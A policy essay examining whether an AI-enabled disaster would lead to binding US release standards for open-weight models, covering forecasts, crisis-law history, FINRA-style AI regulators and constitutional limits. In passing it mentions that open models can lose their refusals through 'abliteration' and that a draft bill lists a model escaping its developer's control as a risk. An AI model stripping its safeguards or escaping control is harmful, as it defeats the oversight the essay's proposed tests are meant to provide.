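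A cyberattack is probably the most likely disaster to lead to release standards, although a biological attack would make a stronger case for them. Forecasters consider cyberattacks one of the most likely causes of a major AI disaster, and everyone would notice immediately if a hospital couldn't treat patients or a city lost electricity. Part of the remedy may already exist in the classified hacking tests that Trump's June order called for.

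A cyberattack on hospitals or the power grid might not lead to release standards. Criminals attacked hospitals long before AI could help them, so investigators would need some sign that a model had made the attack worse, such as an unusual number of simultaneous break-ins. Victims also often make their own mistakes. If a hospital had left an old flaw unrepaired, as Equifax did, Congress might regulate hospitals instead of models. For the power grid, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission could order stronger security standards without a new law, and that would probably happen first.

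Mass fraud may do more financial damage than any of the others but have the least effect on release rules. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022, but no single day or victim stands out in that total. Fraudsters don't need the most capable models, so a rule limited to the largest ones would leave them plenty of alternatives. Governments are more likely to press banks to refund victims, require websites to remove fake accounts and let victims sue.

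A conventional attack that kills 50 or more people is perhaps the easiest of the five to imagine. Police would often recover the attacker's phone or computer, so they could often prove that he had used AI. According to CSIS, Indian investigators reportedly alleged that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi had learned about explosives from YouTube and ChatGPT. He may have learned as much from YouTube as from ChatGPT, which would make it harder to blame AI for the attack. To prevent such an attack, a rule on releasing models would have to require removing ordinary knowledge of chemistry or engineering from them.

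The article in Breaking Defense warns that a major attack could bring direct regulation of safety filters, compulsory data collection and surveillance, export controls, and limits on distributing models. Only the last would do much about open weights. Surveillance seems more likely, because it is the usual response to terrorism and hosted services already have the data. Victims' families might also sue the developer, but they would struggle to prove what a downloaded model had contributed to the attack.

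But American politics doesn't follow these distinctions exactly. The GAO's test involved conventional attacks and hosted chatbots. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested it and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, promised a hearing and possibly mandatory testing before release. An attack that had little to do with open weights could therefore lead to compulsory tests that cover them. If the tests checked only whether a model refuses harmful requests, an open model could pass and lose its refusals within days of publication. Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test* reproduces the summary of an article proposing a better test, which would measure how well an open model resists abliteration before its release.

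The same article says the government's existing agreements with developers cover tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Nobody appears to have plans to test systematically how leading models respond to someone preparing a conventional terrorist attack, so officials would have almost nothing to build on after one.

The origin of the model could matter more than the kind of attack. Some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so any of these incidents could well involve one. American legislators could not easily punish a Chinese developer, but they could ban its products, as the Trump administration was already considering in July 2026.

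A general ban on open models would be easy to explain to voters but would hardly hinder an attacker, who could use an existing copy. It might still make the models less convenient to use by stopping American companies from hosting and improving them.

A disaster with a Chinese model could also weaken the case for release standards in the United States. American developers would argue that the standards would hold them back while doing nothing about the model that caused the harm. This is the collective-action problem again, and the argument has some force. But if the disaster frightened both governments, it could strengthen the case for standards, since China has proposed export limits on some AI hacking tools and might want common rules. Common rules would require an agreement between rivals, while American legislators could pass an import ban on their own.

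### A rough estimate

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel about AI disasters. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, defines a major harm event as one driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and 35% among the general public.

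If such an event does occur, the experts gave even odds that it will happen by 2035. Multiplying the two figures gives a chance of about 31% by 2035. Only some of these events would lead to release standards, and the institute did not ask how many. The rest of the calculation uses assumptions:

| Step | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| A major AI harm event occurs by 2035 (survey) | 31% | 31% |
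| It involves deliberate misuse (assumed) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The attacker used an open-weight model (assumed) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The public gets proof of this (assumed) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Governments respond with binding release standards (assumed) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Result | about 1% | about 6% |

Each assumption applies only if the earlier steps have happened. Forecasters in the survey most often expected a major event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They ranked deliberate weaponisation of AI lower, alongside transport accidents. But most cyberattacks are deliberate too, so 0.6 for misuse is not absurd.

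The other three assumptions have less support. Attackers have good reasons to prefer open models, but most documented cases involve hosted ones. Proof may come less than half the time when a downloaded model leaves no record. The response figures also look high compared with the historical cases, in which the rules were weak when the threat came from outside attackers, as with chemical plants and the Equifax breach. If the last figure were 0.2, the cautious result would fall to about 0.4%.

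Multiplying medians is also crude, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of a disaster at 20%, 60% and 90%, and the chance that it comes early at 80%, 50% and 10%, respectively. The medians, 60% and 50%, multiply to 30%. But the experts' own combined estimates are 16%, 30% and 9%, so their median is 16%. The real panel's figure might be higher or lower than 31%, and calculating it would require the individual answers.

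The estimate leaves out some things that would raise it. The survey's threshold of $100 billion is a hundred times the one in the American state laws, and a cyberattack costing $5 billion could easily prompt legislation. The calculation also covers only one disaster, though several might occur. Finally, the experts answered before the break-in at Hugging Face, which may have made some of them more worried.

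Other omissions would lower the estimate. A law might not take effect until years after 2035, as the grid standards took almost four years after the blackout. The estimate also has no separate step for the possibility that the developer is Chinese, or for the need to prove that the model made a difference. The last assumption has to account for all of these, so 0.5 looks high.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises calculations of AI catastrophe that look precise but depend on unexamined assumptions. The article claims no special knowledge of AI, but its criticism also applies to the calculation here, which is useful mainly for showing how quickly a chain of fairly likely steps becomes unlikely. Even with generous values for every step, four-fifths of the major events would not lead to release standards through this route.

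The panel was much more confident that governments would restrict a release for some other reason. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, with 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. The experts' timing estimates for a major harm event put a quarter of the probability before about 2031, which implies about a 16% chance of one by then. They apparently think a government is about three times as likely to restrict a release by 2030 as AI is to cause a major harm event by 2031.

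The two forecasts cover different events, because a government can block one model without adopting a standard for all of them. The experts who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold its Mythos model and the European Commission's powers under Article 93. Those who expected a late one thought that voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary and that governments tend to regulate how people use a product rather than its publication.

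Two days after the survey closed, the American government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models. A similar government order issued before a release would satisfy the forecast, even if it applied to a closed model and no rule for open weights followed.

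## Would an enforcement body built beforehand make the hurried rules better?

If a disaster pushed Congress to regulate AI model releases, Congress would probably write the rules before anyone fully understood what had gone wrong. An enforcement body that already had draft standards and trained testers could improve those rules and shorten the wait between the law and the first enforceable standard. It would do much less to speed up the passage of the law, and a badly designed body could lead to weaker rules than Congress would otherwise have passed.

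### Are hurried rules worse?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that laws passed in a crisis are predictably flawed. Her evidence comes from American financial regulation. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she describes a pattern in which Congress passes major financial laws only in a crisis, when it has little information about what happened, and therefore adopts "off-the-rack solutions" that often fit the problem badly. The laws turn out to have flaws, partly because markets keep changing, and Congress struggles to correct them because American checks and balances make any existing law hard to change.

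*How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (The Regulatory Review, 2018) quotes the view that Congress "acts most swiftly precisely when greater deliberateness is called for". Romano's main remedy is to have crisis laws and the regulations that implement them expire after a set period, with an automatic review before any renewal.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, agrees about the timing but draws the opposite conclusion. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* he traces the link between crashes and reform back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. In ordinary times the financial industry lobbies constantly, while the people who would benefit from regulation are scattered and mostly not paying attention. Only a crash makes enough of them angry at once to beat the lobby. A legislature that waited until it understood the problem would miss its chance. Coffee (2018) therefore defends the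 Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He considers it imperfect but full of important reforms, such as a new consumer protection bureau and the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading on their own account.

Coffee's argument also counts against expiry dates, because the public will have lost interest by the time the date arrives, while lobbyists will still be paying attention. An expiry date can end even a programme that the industry it regulates supports, as happened with chemical security in 2023.

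Both scholars may exaggerate the role of crises. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) argues that a wide range of events leads to financial laws, that one determined sponsor usually assembles a temporary coalition for each law, and that the resulting laws are often novel. If so, Romano's pattern doesn't always hold. But this section is about a statute that does follow a disaster, and her warning about poor information seems hard to dispute in that case.

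Her warning about ready-made remedies is harder for supporters of a pre-built body to answer, because the body would be a ready-made remedy. It would be better than the usual ones only if people had designed it for this problem and tested it before the disaster.

### Enron and the audit regulator

The collapse of Enron gives some support to both sides. The energy trader filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits and hidden debts. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, which gave Andersen a reason not to upset Enron. In June 2002 the telecoms company WorldCom, another Andersen client, disclosed a larger accounting fraud. The Senate passed the final version of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act 99 to 0, and President Bush signed it on 30 July, less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy.

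Coffee's view explains why the Act passed. In 2000, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to stop auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. The accounting firms lobbied Congress, and he settled for a weaker rule that relied largely on disclosure of fees. Sarbanes-Oxley banned most of this work, which Congress seems unlikely to have done in 2000.

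Romano's view explains what went wrong afterwards. Section 404 of the Act requires managers to assess their company's internal financial controls and, at most listed companies, requires the auditor to check that assessment. The SEC had predicted an average cost of about $91,000 a company, not counting the auditor's fee. One survey of mostly large companies found they spent more than $4 million each in the first year. Regulators eased the auditing standard in 2007, but Congress did not permanently exempt the smallest companies from the auditor's check until 2010, when it passed the Dodd-Frank Act in response to the financial crisis.

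The Act also created a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Accountants had previously regulated themselves, with the big firms reviewing one another's work, overseen by a private board that the profession funded. In early January 2002, about a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte completed its review of Andersen and gave it a clean report. The private board's members voted to disband later that month, after the SEC's chairman proposed replacing it.

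Any firm that audits a listed company must register with the new board, which inspects firms and can fine them. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its rules. The board needed standards at once, so in April 2003, less than nine months after the Act, it adopted the profession's existing ones as "interim" standards. Two decades later it was still replacing some of them.

Congress got rid of the accountants' own overseer, but the new regulator kept the accountants' rules. NERC fared better after the 2003 blackout because the companies at fault had broken its rules. An AI standards body that had approved the model used in an attack would be in a position more like that of the accountants' overseer than NERC's. Its draft standards would probably be more useful to Congress than the body itself, which is a good reason to publish them where a successor could use them.

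### What early preparation could save

After the 2003 blackout Congress took 24 months to pass a law, and it was another 22 before the first standards became enforceable.

If open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed models, any dangerous ability that a closed model has on the day of a disaster will probably be in a model anyone can download about four months later. That is 42 months before standards on the grid's timetable would become binding. Even the six months that the Interior Department took to impose safety programmes on offshore drillers would be too slow. Rules on either timetable could only help with later generations of models.

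A body built beforehand could eliminate much of the 22-month wait after the law passes. Congress could name the body in the statute and give its provisional standards legal force on the day the president signs, and a government supervisor could correct them later. The grid regulator instead reviewed the standards before they had legal force.

Correcting standards later is especially risky with open weights, because nobody can recall a dangerous model published under a standard that was too lenient. If a provisional standard is too strict, the supervisor can relax it after a month and the developer can publish then. Provisional standards for open models should therefore be stricter than seems ideal, with a short deadline for review so that the strictness doesn't last.

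While powerful opponents still object to a draft, having it ready does little to shorten the 24 months before Congress passes the law.

Speed still matters after the first standards are written, because tests go out of date. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, can make minor rule changes at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger rewrites often take a few months. NERC's slowness is probably partly due to its stakeholder votes, so an AI body that needs to act quickly should avoid such votes.

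### The plans of 2026

In April 2026, Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, argued for a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI. He proposed building it from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group through which leading developers coordinate on managing risk. Every major developer except xAI belonged to the Forum at the time. Membership is voluntary, and the Forum has no legal authority or government supervisor.

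In Thomas's example of how an SRO would work, a developer whose new model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk would have to run further safety tests and submit the results before release. If the results were poor, it would have to reduce the danger or hold the model back. If it released the model without finishing the process, the SRO could suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law. For an open-weight model, protection would depend entirely on the tests before release.

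In June, Google published a plan for a similar body, called a "FARO". On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed his own version in an essay. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), Hassabis wanted the leading developers to pay for the body and its board to include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, they could become compulsory for any model distributed in the United States. Elon Musk and the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI praised the essay.

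Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a body that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. The report, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), said it was unclear who would fund the body, what tests it would use and what the SEC would do. It also did not describe any rules for open or foreign models.

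Thomas's second article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), has the most detail on both. Any company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the state laws, would have to join the SRO. Foreign companies would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. The government supervisor, rather than the SRO, would write the rules for open-weight models and keep a register of those that had passed its tests. American companies could deploy only open-weight models on this register, and would have to declare under penalty that they had not fine-tuned them to weaken the safeguards. Cloud companies could not offer a foreign closed model unless the SRO had certified it.

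The register would probably do little to prevent a misuse disaster, because someone planning an attack would download an unregistered model and run it secretly. Thomas concedes that rules on foreign models would cover companies better than individuals, but says business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. That may be right for accidents and ordinary security failures, but it is much less convincing for terrorism.

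Hassabis's scheme would come closer to a release standard once it was compulsory, because publishing weights is a way of distributing a model. It would cover American developers of open models, but a Chinese developer could still publish its weights on a website outside the United States, where Americans could download them. Google's long-term solution, as Thomas describes it, is for each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. No other plan solves this problem better, but this one requires an agreement between the United States and China.

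California has taken a different approach. Thomas described SB 813, then still a bill, as setting up a state commission to license private "independent verification organizations". A developer that chose to have its models checked would gain some protection from liability. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, wrote on 2 December that the state would soon begin designating and overseeing such organizations. They could train people to do the testing a compulsory standard would need. But a voluntary scheme doesn't solve the collective-action problem, because the developer most likely to release a dangerous model is the least likely to ask for a check.

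No federal body of this kind existed in early December, although Hassabis had wanted one running before the end of the year. Officials presented the plan to Trump and the leading companies in mid-August. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told Trump that he opposed it, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog*. He had also written that delaying a release by even a month would put America's lead over China at serious risk, and Hassabis's 30-day test could cause such a delay. The plan was still under review in early September, and at the end of that month Trump signed the White House Accord, which created no regulator.

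CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies in the Accord agreed on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days from 4 October, or until about the start of February, to recommend how to oversee AI.

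### Could a voluntary body prevent a stronger law?

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) gives the standard economic account of how voluntary action can forestall regulation. In its model, the public must spend resources to campaign for a law, and companies can voluntarily improve just enough to make the campaign not worthwhile.

Suppose a law would bring the public benefits worth 10, and winning it would cost 4 in time and money. If companies volunteer safety measures worth 7, a campaign would gain only 3 more and cost 4, so nobody campaigns. The public gets 7 instead of the 6 it would have had after paying for a campaign, and the companies avoid a stricter law. Self-regulation can therefore leave both sides better off under some conditions. As evidence, the three economists found that companies cut their toxic emissions more where conservation groups had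 more members and regulation was a more credible threat.

When people are angry after a disaster, the cost of a campaign might fall from 4 to 1, which would make gaining 3 more worthwhile. Voluntary measures that were enough to prevent a law before the disaster may not be enough afterwards. On this account, the main effect of a voluntary AI body would be to make Congress less likely to pass laws before a disaster. Some of those laws would be much stricter than an SRO. For instance, Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework would require federal approval before the release of high-risk systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

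The example also assumes that the public knows what the voluntary measures are worth. If they are worth 2 but people believe they are worth 7, companies can avoid regulation with weak measures. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had this weakness until researchers could compare members' emissions with those of other companies. An AI body should therefore publish enough of its test results for outsiders to judge how strict it is, though it could not publish those that would help attackers.

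Events in 2026 partly fit the model, since officials were considering an industry-funded regulator in August and accepted a voluntary accord in September. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) had already complained that every binding review proposed in Washington ended up voluntary. But Trump disliked compulsory review before any of these plans existed, so the Accord may not have replaced anything he would have signed.

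The history of stockbroking is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that a private body will block public regulation. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left exchanges to govern themselves, while the government, as one SEC chairman put it, kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". In 1975, 41 years later, Congress gave the SEC much more power over the exchanges' rules and discipline. The Cato Institute describes this as self-regulation gradually turning into federal administration, and regards it as a warning.

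Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) that self-regulation can be only a small part of a larger system. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, under an agency that Congress created. An AI body set up now would have no such laws to enforce and no such agency above it. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" from Hassabis's voluntary stage to a mandatory one. The simplest roadmap would set a fixed date for the change. If that date came before a disaster, the body might also get its legal power without a disaster having to happen first.

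### Incumbents and bad thresholds

Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, while FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms. Each member would have much more influence over the body than a typical brokerage has over FINRA, and the members could agree on rules that suit them and burden newcomers. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, has warned against companies using safety to win regulations that create an anti-competitive "moat".

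Thomas replies that training a leading model already costs billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance would hardly matter. This is a good answer for companies that sell access to closed models, but a weaker one for open-weight developers. A rule that safeguards must survive an attempt to remove them would cost a closed developer almost nothing, since outsiders can't alter its weights, but it might stop an open developer from publishing at all. Such a rule could be justified, but closed developers shouldn't be the ones to decide, because they would have a commercial reason to support it even if it weren't.

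Thomas's July plan limits members' control of the body better than his April one. The April plan gave every member a seat on the board, while the July plan has members elect a minority of the board, with independent governors outnumbering them by two or three. FINRA's board, by comparison, has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Thomas would also have the government supervisor set the membership threshold, because members would otherwise set it to suit themselves. A levy on companies that supply computing power would fund the body, so it would not depend on a few developers for money.

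An independent majority does not guarantee a strict regulator. Kahn reports that a former head of enforcement at FINRA thinks its fines are too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. SLCG, a consultancy that advises on securities lawsuits, found that FINRA labeled no firms "restricted" in the first year it could, though at least 13 appeared to deserve it. SLCG's clients may include people suing brokers, so it has an interest in the question. But the advocacy group Better Markets is also critical of FINRA, and expects an AI equivalent without a government agency behind it to be weaker than FINRA.

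Thomas thinks AI developers would want their rivals inspected, because each rule costs some companies more than others. That seems plausible, since they compete much harder than nuclear utilities do. But they would also share an interest in lenient rules for everyone, and rivalry would not prevent that.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes splitting the work, with AI companies paying for shared testing equipment but not for deciding what counts as safe. This looks sensible, because an evaluator has less room to be lenient when someone else has set the pass mark. But the proposal needs public or charitable money before any disaster has created a demand for spending it.

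Preparing early could also lock in a bad threshold, and Anthropic's draft federal bill shows how. The draft, which became public in October, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

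The Anthropic draft uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion as the test for stopping a release, while the state laws use similar figures to define the risks that a developer must assess and describe. Evidence that justifies a warning may fall well short of proving to a judge that a catastrophe is imminent. Proof would be hardest for open weights, because the government would have to make its case before publication, when nobody has yet misused the model. If Congress had adopted the draft the week after a disaster, it might have created a power that the government could hardly ever use.

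Critics attacked the draft, however, and Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it, without anyone having to repeal a law. A draft that people argue over for a year is likely to have fewer flaws than one that Congress first sees in an emergency, provided that it is published. Anthropic had shared this one privately, and the public saw it only because someone leaked it.

### Constitutional limits

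Courts might strike down a private AI regulator, or at least some of its powers. Congress may use private bodies to help run a regulatory programme, but it generally cannot give them power to coerce people unless a public agency keeps the final say. Lawyers call this limit the private nondelegation doctrine.

In the leading recent case, which involved the brokerage Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court concluded in 2024, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits, because expulsion could end the firm's business. FINRA changed its rules. A district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge in April 2026, according to *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article that supports a narrow AI body. Horse racing's self-regulatory body has faced similar lawsuits.

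An AI body that could block a release would have comparable power over developers, so it would need comparable supervision. The Cato Institute argues that loose supervision may make the arrangement unconstitutional, while tight supervision brings the appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

Cato proposes separating testing from enforcement. Private organizations would develop tests and carry out audits, with one for cybersecurity under the federal cybersecurity agency, one for biological risks under the health department, and so on. A federal agency would make any decision to suspend or exclude a model, or promptly review it before it took effect. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, would set common minimum standards. A developer of a general-purpose model would have to satisfy several bodies, and Cato admits that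 some developers might look for the most lenient one.

For open weights, this division is probably better than a full copy of FINRA. The private body could test a model and report a failure, and the agency could then order a hold on publication for a few weeks while it reviewed the result. That is much less severe than expelling a firm from its industry.

Morgan (2026) makes a more sweeping objection in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires people who exercise real executive power to be appointed in particular ways, usually by presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. FINRA's officials are not, so Morgan considers both FINRA and any copy of it unconstitutional. FINRA continues to operate, and Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which had recently made this argument in court.

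The audit regulator created after Enron could be a model for avoiding the problem. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rules that made its members hard to remove, but left the regulator in place. The SEC appoints those members, and a government agency could likewise appoint the members of an AI body. But Thomas wants a private board partly because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, and a board that such an agency appointed would be easier for a president to influence. Congress may have to choose between a body that is more likely to survive a legal challenge and one that is more independent of the president.

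### What should exist on the day of a disaster

A draft statute would matter most. It should be public and short, define which models it covers, count publishing weights as release, name the supervisor and give provisional standards immediate force. Supporters would also need to settle in advance whether it overrides state laws, since that dispute has stopped other bills. Several drafts existed in December 2026, but Congress had not agreed on any.

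The provisional standards should consist of tests whose results an outsider can check, much as NERC rewrote its loose policies as measurable rules before Congress acted. Open models should also be tested after someone has tried to remove their safeguards. The tests won't be very accurate. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, two of whose authors were senior AI officials at the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute, there is no settled science of testing advanced models. The standards should therefore state how uncertain each result is and what happens when a model falls close to the passing threshold.

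Someone would also have to run the tests. The law professor Kevin Frazier argues in a paper's abstract, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), that existing government systems are not suited to detecting these risks or judging developers' precautions. CAISI is the obvious place to build that capacity, but its director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already dropped its first choice because he once worked for Anthropic. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, which is why he wants industry money and private salaries. The testers would also need a legal right to see models before release, because developers now grant access case by case and can refuse it. The body would need strong security from the start, because it would hold the most dangerous models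 before anyone else did and foreign spies would try hard to get in.

An independent investigator would help with Romano's main complaint, that Congress legislates before it knows what happened. It should be separate from the standards body, which might have approved the model involved. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes but doesn't regulate airlines, is a reasonable example to follow. An AI investigator would need authority to make developers, cloud companies and websites preserve their records within hours. Clayton's task force is considering compulsory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Reports from developers would be useful after an accident in their own systems, but they would reveal little about someone using a downloaded model at home.

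Developers also need protection from antitrust law before they can agree on much. A court might treat a promise among competitors not to publish certain models as an illegal restriction on competition. Some oil companies had the same worry before the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on national security supplies, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that is exempt from antitrust liability. Developers could then begin writing standards and send them to CAISI for approval. The government could refuse to buy from companies that didn't comply, which would make the standards binding in practice for some developers before Congress acted. This threat would have little effect on a developer that gives its weights away and doesn't sell to the government.

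The last item is a review date. The Washington Examiner article proposes that any compulsory AI regime should end after five years unless Congress votes to renew it. Technical tests become outdated faster than institutions do, so it would be better to review the tests every few months and the statute every few years. The reviews should be automatic, but the rules should stay in force until Congress or the supervisor changes them, because a developer could publish a dangerous model during a lapse of even a few weeks.
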